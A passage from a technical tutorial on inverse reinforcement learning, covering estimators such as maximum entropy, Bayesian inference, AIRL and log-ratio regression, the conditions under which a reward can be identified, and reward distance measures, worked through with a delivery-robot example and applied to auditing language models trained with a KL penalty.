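where $\phi(\xi)$ holds the component totals along the trajectory. This is the formula behind the robot's predicted shares.

The best weights are the ones that make the observed trajectories most probable. For $m$ trajectories, the average log-probability is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\xi_i \mid w) = w \cdot \hat{\mu} - \log Z(w),$$

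where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the observed component totals. To climb this function, the analyst needs its gradient. The first term contributes $\hat{\mu}$. The second contributes

$$\nabla_w \log Z(w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \sum_{\xi} \phi(\xi) \exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right) = \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\, \phi(\xi),$$

which is the average of the component totals under the current model. Therefore

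$$\nabla_w L(w) = \hat{\mu} - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[\phi(\xi)\right].$$

The gradient is the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If the real robot delivers more often than the model predicts, each update raises the delivery weight, and if it picks up fewer coins than predicted, each update lowers the coin weight. The updates stop when the observed and predicted expectations match. Every local maximum of $L$ is also a global maximum, so the updates will reach one from any starting point if the step size is small enough.

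With all weights at zero, the model takes each route a third of the time. The table follows the robot from there.

| Component | Observed mean | Predicted mean at zero weights | First gradient | Final weight | Generating weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.233 | 1.30 | 2.79 |
| Steps | 4.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Coins | 0.3 | 0.333 | −0.033 | −1.18 | 0.31 |

The largest entry in the first gradient is for steps, and it has the wrong sign. The real robot walks more than the uniform model predicts because deliveries take more walking than giving up, and the model doesn't yet distinguish the two. An update with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.023, 0.04, −0.003) and the predicted shares to 34%, 36% and 30%, so route B is now the most likely. The next gradient is (0.20, 0.28, −0.06), so the coin weight now falls twice as fast. Near the end, each update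 removes only about 1% of the remaining error, so the fit takes several hundred updates.

The final weights reproduce the 60/30/10 split exactly but have the wrong sign on both steps and coins. On these three routes, the number of coins is determined by the other two components, so all the weight vectors along a line fit equally well. Gradient ascent from zero ends at the point on that line closest to zero.

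Three routes are easy to list, but in a real environment the number of paths grows exponentially with path length. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the states instead of listing every path. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and computes, for each state, the sum of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all the ways of continuing from there. An action's probability is the share of that sum that goes through it. The forward pass starts from the initial state, applies those probabilities step by step and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its components and summing over states gives the predicted means.

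They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and the components were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The fitted weights are also easy to interpret when converted to seconds. For example, each additional road segment counts as an extra 1.4 seconds, in addition to the effects of the route's other features. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the experiment tests how well the model predicts routes but gives little evidence about whether drivers dislike hard left turns as much as the model implies.

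The 2008 formula is only approximate when the environment is random. Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy of whole trajectories includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, and that this biases the model towards risky actions. The maximum causal entropy model, a 2010 version by Ziebart and others, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Its gradient is again the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones.

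### Bayesian inference

The three wrong-looking numbers in the table come without any warning that other numbers would fit as well. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method of 2007 returns a probability distribution over rewards. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, which in the notation used for the behavioural models reads

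$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i,t} \frac{\exp\left(\lambda\, Q^*(s_t^i, a_t^i)\right)}{\sum_{a} \exp\left(\lambda\, Q^*(s_t^i, a)\right)}.$$

$P(R)$ is the *prior*, the analyst's belief before seeing any data, and the product is the probability of the observed actions under Boltzmann rationality. Computing this product requires a separate $Q^*$ for each candidate reward. There are too many rewards to check them all, so the original method uses a random walk that visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability given the data. A variant that needs less computation searches for only the single most probable reward and does not estimate the rest of the distribution.

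Suppose the robot's analyst starts with a normal prior for each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited runs, her belief about the step weight would have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.33. If she had started with a standard deviation of 3, she would end with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. Both means match the maximum-entropy estimate, but she can also see from the spread that the data don't determine whether the weight is positive or negative. The remaining spread is proportional to the standard deviation she chose for the prior.

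Methods without an explicit prior can still have an implicit one. Rawat and Rust credit Ramachandran and Amir with showing that the reward chosen by Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method is the most probable one under a prior in which most rewards are near zero.

Ziebart and colleagues object to Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model. As with the two doors, if two of three equally good routes share their first stretch of road, the model gives those two 25% each and the separate route 50%. The split changes on the return trip. On the taxi data, this model matched 77.3% of the distance, against 78.8% for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy also gave the withheld trips probabilities that were, on average, nearly three times higher. Whether this counts against the Bayesian method depends on the agent, because the 50/25/25 split would be the right prediction for one that plans well but occasionally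 slips at individual junctions.

Shinde and Doshi used the variant that needs less computation on logs of real cyberattacks. They reconstructed each attacker's actions from low-level records of processes and files, then fitted weights for six reward components, including an action's impact and whether it leaves evidence. They had no true weights to check against either, so they compared the results with those of a second inverse method. This comparison can reveal results that depend on the choice of method, but both methods used the same six components and the same model of the attacked computer, so they would share any mistakes in those.

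### Adversarial training

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a loop. In each round, one part builds a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and the other part searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function. Adversarial methods replace the linear classifier with a neural network and alternate between updating the network and updating the policy.

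Ho and Ermon's version of 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning, copies behaviour well, but its classifier is a poor reward. Rawat and Rust explain that its output depends on how often each policy reaches each state, and so on the environment in which the training took place. Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in 2018 to separate the reward from the environment. They restrict the classifier to the form

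$$D(s, a, s') = \frac{\exp f(s, a, s')}{\exp f(s, a, s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the observed agent rather than the learner's current policy $\pi$. Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the neural networks $g$ and $h$ so that $D$ separates observed steps from the learner's. The second uses reinforcement learning to change $\pi$ so that $D$ labels more of $\pi$'s steps as observed. At the end of training, $g$ is the recovered reward.

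The reason $g$ should resemble a reward lies in the maximum causal entropy model. If both policies visit the same states equally often, the best possible classifier outputs $\pi_{\text{obs}} / (\pi_{\text{obs}} + \pi)$, where $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed policy. So $\exp f$ must equal $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and no randomness in the environment, that model gives

$$\log \pi_{\text{obs}}(a \mid s) = Q^S(s, a) - V^S(s) = R(s, a) + \gamma V^S(s') - V^S(s).$$

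This has the same form as $f$, with $R$ in place of $g$ and $V^S$ in place of $h$. But $g$ need not equal $R$, because changes in $g$ and $h$ can offset each other. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. They found that such rewards still worked after a change in the environment that made the older method fail.

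AIRL assumes the same behavioural model as maximum entropy but needs only samples, not a formula for the transitions. It also returns a network, whereas the other methods return a short list of weights. An analyst who wants weights can restrict $g$ to a weighted sum of her components, but this gives up the network's main advantage, which a 2023 result by Kaji and colleagues, cited by Rawat and Rust, demonstrates. Maximum entropy matches the averages that the analyst listed, whereas a flexible classifier needs no such list and finds the averages on which the two policies differ most. For example, it could detect that the robot's coins matter even if the analyst hadn't thought of them, provided the recorded state includes them.

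### Regression when the reference policy is known

All four estimators ignore the reference policy from which the observed policy was trained. An auditor who has that reference policy can derive a much simpler estimator from the closed-form solution for KL-regularised training. The derivation below is based on that formula, not on experimental results.

Write the reward as $R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(x, y)$. If training reached the optimum, the log-ratio of a response is

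$$\ell(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(x, y) - \log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the components, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. To remove that term, the auditor takes several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average from each quantity. With a tilde for the centred values,

$$\tilde{\ell}(x, y) = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\, \tilde{\phi}_k(x, y).$$

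This is an ordinary linear regression. The auditor stacks the centred log-ratios from many prompts into a vector $\tilde{\ell}$ and the centred component scores into a matrix $\tilde{\Phi}$, and least squares gives

$$\widehat{w / \beta} = \left(\tilde{\Phi}^\top \tilde{\Phi}\right)^{-1} \tilde{\Phi}^\top \tilde{\ell}.$$

Without knowing $\beta$, she can't tell how large any weight is, but she can divide one weight by another to learn, for example, how many extra words a correct answer is worth. Centring removes any component that is the same for all responses to a prompt, such as the prompt's topic. The weight of such a component stays unknown, but it had no influence on the policy.

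Hamidieh and colleagues centre their data in the same way, but their regression predicts a reward from the log-ratios of several models. The regression here predicts a single model's log-ratio from the components.

To apply this to the robot, suppose that before training it took each route a third of the time and that $\beta = 1$. The log-ratios of routes A, B and C are then log 1.8, log 0.9 and log 0.3, or 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. After centring they are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The matrix inverse doesn't exist here because the three components overlap, but we can use a solver that picks the smallest weights that fit. It returns (1.30, 0.24, −1.18), the same weights that gradient ascent reached after several hundred steps. The regression is faster, but it extracts no more information from three routes than the other methods do.

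The formula's main advantage is that it holds for every response to which the reference policy gives positive probability, including responses that neither model would often write. The auditor can therefore write the responses herself. To find out how much mentioning a goblin changes the reward, she can take an answer that mentions one, write a second version without it, and compute both log-ratios, which takes four probability calculations. If training fell short of the optimum, her choice of responses affects the estimated weights, because least squares fits best where she has the most data.

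An auditor with no access to probabilities can still use the idea if she can sample both models. She draws one response from each for the same prompt and fits a classifier that has to tell which is which. Under the closed form, the probability that $y_1$ came from the trained model and $y_2$ from the reference model, and not the other way round, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta} \left(\phi_k(x, y_1) - \phi_k(x, y_2)\right)\right)}.$$

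$Z(x)$ cancels, leaving a logistic regression on the differences in component scores. This resembles the AIRL classifier, with the reference model in place of the learner. Because the reference model is fixed, there is no policy to train.

All of this relies on the closed form, which trained models follow to varying degrees. Hamidieh and colleagues compared closed-form predictions for combinations of rewards with small language models trained on those combinations. With GRPO, an algorithm that trains on the model's own fresh responses, the trained model was closer to the prediction than to the reference model in all 32 cases. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of ranked pairs, this was true in only 13 of 32. Both training recipes also discarded the scale of the reward, so the trained models moved about equally far from the reference model however large the reward was. For models trained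 this way, even an auditor who knows $\beta$ should trust only the ratios between weights.

### What the estimators cost

The expensive part is nearly always the forward problem.

| Method | Assumed behaviour | Forward problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (Abbeel and Ng) | None, if the aim is only to match the expert | A full reinforcement learning run per round | Policies with matching feature expectations |
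| Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy | One soft solution and one forward pass per update | One weight vector |
| Bayesian | Boltzmann rationality | A new $Q^*$ for each candidate reward | A distribution over rewards |
| AIRL | Maximum causal entropy | One policy, updated alongside the classifier | A reward network |
| Log-ratio regression | KL-regularised optimum | None | Weights divided by $\beta$ |

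Rawat and Rust note that policy iteration, a standard exact method, takes a number of operations per step that grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states requires eight times as many operations per step. A grid with ten points in each of ten dimensions already has ten billion states. In 2016, guided cost learning introduced one way to reduce this computation by solving the forward problem only partially. It improves the policy for only a few iterations before each change to the reward, and reweights the resulting samples to correct for the unfinished policy.

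Hotz and Miller's estimator, published in economics in 1993, avoids the repetition by starting from the observed policy. For each state and action, the analyst computes $F(s, a)$, the expected discounted total of each reward component after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the *observed* policy. With a linear reward, the value of an action is $w \cdot F(s, a)$ plus a correction for the policy's randomness. Neither $F$ nor the correction depends on the weights, so the analyst computes them only once, by solving one set of linear equations per component and one more for the correction. She then estimates the weights by logistic regression. However, she must first estimate the policy from the data, and errors in that estimate carry over into the weights.

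Several recent methods build on this. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt that learns the equivalent of $F$ directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, and then adjusts the final regression so that errors in the first stage affect the result less. GLADIUS (2025) uses one neural network for the value of each action and another for the expected value of the next state, and obtains the reward by subtraction. It requires the reward of one action in every state to be known beforehand. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrite the equations to remove the inner loop, and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, even with a neural network as the reward. These speed-ups are for the choice models economists use, which are far smaller than a modern AI system.

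A trained network suits this approach better than people do. Economists have to estimate how often a car buyer in a given situation would choose each car, often from only a few cases. An auditor with the network's weights can compute the exact probability of every action in any state, so the first stage of Hotz and Miller's method takes almost no work and adds no error. She still has to estimate $F$, which she can do by restarting the policy after each action and averaging the component totals over the resulting runs.

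## When can the true reward be identified, and when can it not?

More runs would not help the delivery robot's auditor. Three route shares contain only two independent ratios, so she gets two equations however long she watches. With $w_d$, $w_s$ and $w_c$ for the weights on deliveries, steps and coins, they are

$$-2w_s - w_c = \log\tfrac{60}{30} \approx 0.69, \qquad w_d + 2w_s = \log\tfrac{60}{10} \approx 1.79.$$

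The left equation compares route A with route B, and the right one compares A with C. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, and every vector of the form

$$(w_d, w_s, w_c) = (2.79 - 2t,\; -0.50 + t,\; 0.31 - 2t)$$

solves both. At $t = 0$ the robot likes coins. At $t = 0.4$ the weights are 1.99, −0.10 and −0.49, and it dislikes them. Moving from 0 to $t$ adds $2t$ to the reward of all three routes, which leaves their shares alone. The two wrong estimates met so far lie on the same line: the auditor who forgot about coins landed at about $t = 0.155$, and gradient ascent stopped at about $t = 0.74$.

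A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited observations and a correct behavioural model leave only one candidate reward. The robot's weights are not identifiable, but some combinations of them are. The difference $w_d - w_c$ is 2.48 for every $t$, so the auditor can report that a delivery is worth 2.48 more than a coin without knowing what either is worth.

### A rank condition for the weights

The same check works for any list of components. Suppose the trajectories $\xi_0, \dots, \xi_n$ start from the same situation and follow the maximum-entropy formula. Dividing one probability by another cancels $Z(w)$ and leaves

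$$\log \frac{P(\xi_i)}{P(\xi_0)} = w \cdot \big(\phi(\xi_i) - \phi(\xi_0)\big).$$

The auditor writes each difference $\phi(\xi_i) - \phi(\xi_0)$ as a row of a matrix $D$. If she has data from other starting situations, she adds rows for the differences within each one. The $K$ weights are identifiable exactly when $D$ has rank $K$, meaning that $K$ of its rows are linearly independent. In a single situation, this takes at least $K + 1$ trajectories. The same condition applies to the log-ratio regression, where responses to a prompt replace routes.

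For the robot, the rows are (0, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, 0), so the rank is 2. The experiment suggested earlier, removing the coin from route B, adds the row (0, 2, 0) and raises the rank to 3.

If a reward component has the same total on every trajectory, its differences between trajectories are all zero, and its weight stays unknown. This can happen to natural components, such as "progress towards the goal", measured as the reduction in distance at each step. Without discounting, its total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, which is the same for all runs that start at the same place and reach the goal.

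Full rank may still not be enough in practice. If an analyst includes both word count and token count as reward features for a language model, the two will rise and fall almost together. The data then determine their combined effect much better than their separate weights, so small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in both weights. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the same warning about its equations, where stability depends on the ratio between the matrix's largest singular value and its smallest relevant one.

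### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Requiring the reward to be built from a short list of components excludes most of the functions $R(s, a, s')$ that could explain a policy.

In the extreme case, a constant reward, such as zero, is consistent with anything an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can rule out constant rewards. If we instead assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational, we expect it to pick actions uniformly at random under a constant reward, so a policy that favours some actions rules out a constant reward.

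Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change how an optimal agent behaves. A Boltzmann-rational agent with reward $2R$ and $\lambda = 1$ behaves exactly like one with reward $R$ and $\lambda = 2$, so an observer can determine the scale of its reward only if she knows $\lambda$.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

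$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The return of any trajectory then becomes

$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. The change depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one remains the best. Skalse and Abate credit a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell with the proof that this holds for any transition function and any starting distribution. Noisy behaviour is no more informative. Shaping lowers $Q^*(s, a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, and does the same to the soft values, so it cancels from the action probabilities.

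A robot in a corridor of three rooms receives a reward of 1 for entering the charging dock at the end and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it heads straight for the dock, the rooms have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, starting with the one nearest the dock. Using these values as potentials, with 0 for the dock, gives a shaped reward of 0 for every step forward, including the step into the dock. Stepping back from the room next to the dock gives $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$. A robot with the shaped reward therefore gets nothing for docking and is penalised for every step back, but it behaves the same in this corridor as a robot with the original reward, so an observer could not tell them apart there.

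Adding the same constant to every step's reward is the special case in which the potential is the same everywhere. The proof assumes that runs go on forever, so the analyst models an ending by adding a final state in which the robot stays. For the proof to apply, the constant must be added there too. The delivery robot's step penalty stops when its run ends, so it can affect the robot's choices without contradicting the proof.

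The remaining change, which Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for the right room and 0 for the left have the same average as rewards of 101 for the right and −100 for the left. Impossible transitions can have any reward. For a language model that appends one token at a time, each action has only one outcome, so redistribution affects only impossible transitions.

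### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate build on a 2023 paper by Skalse and others to prove exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour under each standard behavioural model. The last row of the table comes from the closed form for KL-regularised training.

| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that the policy does not reveal | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
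| Optimality | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Usually not |
| Boltzmann rationality, $\lambda$ known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy, $\alpha$ known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Either of these, with $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ unknown | The same, and positive scaling | Yes |
| KL-regularised, one step | Adding any function of the prompt, and positive scaling if $\beta$ is unknown | Yes |

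Optimal behaviour leaves by far the most room. An analyst can choose any number $\psi(s)$ as the new value of each state, and then any reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s, a, s') + \gamma \psi(s')\big] \leq \psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions and only for those. How far the other actions fall short is up to her. A mistake that costs the agent almost nothing under one reward can be a disaster under another, and an agent that never makes mistakes gives no evidence about which is right. Even this result assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If two actions tie and the agent always takes the same one, she can't tell that the other is just as good.

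Noisy behaviour leaves less room. Cao and colleagues give a formula for what remains unknown under maximum causal entropy. If the reward depends only on the state and action, then

$$R(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

For any function $V$, this gives the one reward under which $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $V$ is its soft value function. The policy contains no information about which $V$ is right. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, since the four in each cell must add up to 1, and the remaining 100 degrees of freedom are the values of $V$. Setting $V$ to zero gives $R = \alpha \log \pi$, the reward of an agent that never looks ahead and gets the most reward in each cell from the action it takes most often. An observer needs some information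 about $V$ to separate what the agent gets now from what it expects later.

If the reward is known to be a weighted sum of listed components, one policy is enough to identify the weights when no weighted sum of the components, apart from the one with all weights zero, has the form $V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a) V(s')$. A reward of this form is a shaping term, so the condition fails if, for example, one of the components is discounted progress towards the goal.

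Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, as in the guarantee for AIRL. Cao and colleagues show that Fu and others stated the condition for that guarantee imprecisely, and they provide a corrected one. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. With deterministic transitions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. A robot that always alternates between a day shift and a night shift does not meet this condition. Adding $c$ to every daytime reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night-time reward would not change its behaviour, so we cannot infer how much it likes the day shift itself.

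The auditor can test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. A state-only reward has one unknown per state but must fit the probabilities of all the actions, so no such reward fits most policies. If the equations have no solution, either the reward also depends on actions or her behavioural model is wrong.

### Observing the agent under different conditions

An observer can separate immediate reward from future reward by comparing agents that have the same reward but different discount factors $\gamma$, which set how much they care about the future. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The right door gives $d$ more reward than the left immediately and $v$ more one step later, and the doors are otherwise identical. The observer can calculate the agent's preference for the right door, $d + \gamma v$, from its choice probabilities. One measurement of this preference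 isn't enough to determine both $d$ and $v$. But if the preference is 0.4 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0 for an agent with the same reward and $\gamma = 0.5$, then $v$ must be 1 and $d$ must be −0.5.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. They take two agents that maximise causal entropy with the same reward but different discount factors or transition functions. The formula for $R$ applies to both, and setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. If the equations determine at least one of the value functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For $N$ states and transition matrices $T_a$ and $\tilde{T}_a$, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

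$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T_{a_1} & I - \tilde{\gamma} \tilde{T}_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T_{a_m} & I - \tilde{\gamma} \tilde{T}_{a_m} \end{pmatrix} = 2N - 1.$$

They tested it on a grid of 100 cells where the agent's moves sometimes go astray. With the noise level set to 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other, the condition held and they recovered the reward up to a constant. They also did this by keeping the noise fixed and varying only the discount factor, but that approach requires the available actions to lead to sufficiently different places.

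If the observer has to estimate the transition matrices from samples, a rank test can give the wrong answer, because tiny errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore show that if every estimated matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the rank condition holds for the true matrices whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds $\epsilon \sqrt{2m} \max(\gamma, \tilde{\gamma})$, where $m$ is the number of actions.

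Observing an agent with a deadline can replace observing a second agent. With one step left, the agent's choices depend only on its immediate reward and its final reward. With two steps left, they also depend on one more step of the future, so comparing its behaviour in the same state at different times is like comparing agents with different discount factors. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 theorem of this kind by Kim and others. The theorem requires a reward that does not change over time and a known final reward. If transitions are deterministic, the agent can stay put in its starting state, and every state is at most $n$ moves away, then observing its policy over $n + 1$ steps is enough. The theorem does not help with a language model's tokens, because it requires a moment at which the agent could be in any of the states, and a state made up of 50 tokens of text can only occur after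 50 tokens.

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments herself and infer the reward from an optimal agent, with no informative noise. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In every other state, she then lets the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and the best with probability $1 - p$. The $p$ at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and she can search for it in all the states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole process takes about 21 experiments. It recovers the reward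 up to its scale and an additive constant, provided the true reward isn't the same in every state.

Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze. If an agent always walks to cell x and passes cell y on the way, it may also value y. Trying different walls can reveal whether it does, and how much it values y relative to x. In their example, the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many combinations of a single maze and a rule for selecting a reward, and even the best combination got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5. For several mazes in sequence, they prove that a greedy rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. The rule always picks the maze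 with the largest guaranteed reduction in the set of possible rewards.

All these results assume that the agent knows each environment and has adapted to it. A network that learned in one maze may keep turning left in another out of habit, and solving the equations as if it had chosen that turn for the new maze would give a wrong reward. Rolland and colleagues mention that a single agent in a changing environment is enough, as long as it adapts. For a trained policy, this requires either training that covered many environments or a developer willing to retrain it with the same reward. An auditor with only the finished network can easily change its surroundings, but not its discount factor.

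Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if it evolves unaffected by the agent or the other variables, and prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state contains one. For example, a robot that can't influence the rain would behave the same way whether it gained 5 or lost 5 on every rainy day.

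### Language models trained with a KL penalty

In the one-step model of a chatbot, the prompt has the same role as the weather. The closed form gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term can be anything, because adding $g(x)$ to the reward of every response to $x$ leaves the trained policy unchanged. Where the reference policy has *support*, meaning that it gives the response a positive probability, the only ambiguities are this term and, if $\beta$ is unknown, the reward's scale. The closed form matches the formula of Cao and colleagues with $\gamma = 0$, except for the reference policy. No potential shaping remains, because a one-step problem has no later states.

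An auditor therefore can't compare rewards across prompts. She could learn from one-step behaviour that a model's reward favoured short answers to medical questions, but not whether it gave medical conversations higher scores than legal ones.

If she treats tokens as actions instead, shaping comes back. With a KL penalty on each token and no discounting, the log-ratio of a single token satisfies

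$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the token and $V$ its soft value. Added up over the response, the values cancel except for that of the prompt, so the total reward is identifiable up to the usual prompt-only term. Its division among the tokens is not. If the trained model is much keener than the reference model on the word "goblin", training may have rewarded the word itself, or it may have rewarded the kind of answer that tends to follow. The log-ratio is the same in both cases.

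In principle, the closed form covers every possible response, since a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, but it is much less reliable for rare responses. Suppose the ideal trained policy would give some response a probability of one in a billion, and the real one gives it two in a billion. The auditor's estimate of its reward is then too high by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The same error changes the training objective by only about $4 \times 10^{-10}\beta$, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. In a run with a million samples, the response would probably never have come up, so its log-ratio mostly reflects how the network generalised from other responses.

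An outsider who can only sample faces a different limit, because she can't measure how strongly the reward penalised an answer that never appears. Suppose the reference model gives a certain one-word answer 1% of the time, and the trained model never gives it in 10,000 attempts. She can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is now below about 0.03%, which puts its log-ratio below −3.5. The reward must have penalised the answer, but the samples put no upper bound on the penalty.

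In practice, fitting a flexible reward network to samples makes it uncertain again whether the true reward can be identified. Joselowitz and others found that many different reward models explained the same language model's behaviour.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A measure of how close a recovered reward is to the true one should ignore differences that don't change how policies are ranked. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because $R$ and $100R$ are far apart even though they rank all policies the same way. It can also be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, such as $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$.

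Skalse and Abate trace the first solution to Gleave and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping from both rewards and then calculates a distance from the correlation between what is left. EPIC does not use the environment's transition function. Skalse and Abate's own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), does, and takes three steps:

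1. Remove potential shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, compute its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward, and replace $R(s, a, s')$ with $\mathbb{E}_{S'}[R(s, a, S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')]$.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

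The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose someone replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ is at least as good under $R_2$. The loss under $R_1$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that is the same for all pairs of rewards. Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst case, so a large distance is never a false alarm. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

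The delivery robot example shows how much the distance depends on the environment. If each route counts as one action, step 1 subtracts the average reward of the routes from each route's reward. With the original three routes, the distance between the weights at $t = 0$ and $t = 0.4$ is 0. Without the coin on route B, the distance is about 0.24. If the robot has only two routes that differ by a single coin, the distance is 1, the maximum, because one set of weights rewards the coin and the other penalises it.

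STARC also ignores the reward's scale, which matters for noisy agents. $R$ and $2R$ are at distance 0, but a model trained on $2R$ with the same $\beta$ moves further from its reference policy. An auditor who wants to predict how often a behaviour will occur needs to know the scale as well.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the recovered reward is used only in the environment where the analyst inferred it, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank all policies identically there. A developer training a second robot for the same corridor can use either the docking reward or the wrong-turn penalty.

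The guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition function, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs at the maximum distance of 1. The action with two equally likely rooms shows how this can happen. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the right and left rooms fit just as well as 101 and −100, or −99 and 100. If the chance of the right room rises to 51%, the action is worth 0.51 under the first reward, 2.51 under the second and −1.49 under the third.

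A change of discount factor is just as bad. Suppose the analyst recovers a reward that includes the shaping term $\gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and a developer uses it to train an agent with discount factor $\gamma_2$. The term equals

$$\big(\gamma_2 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\, \Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is shaping for the new agent and has no effect, but the rest is a real reward for arriving in certain states. Since $\Phi$ was arbitrary, that reward can be anything. When the discount factor changes from 0.99 to 0.98, the reward is one hundredth of the potential, so a potential 100 times as large gives a reward of any desired size.

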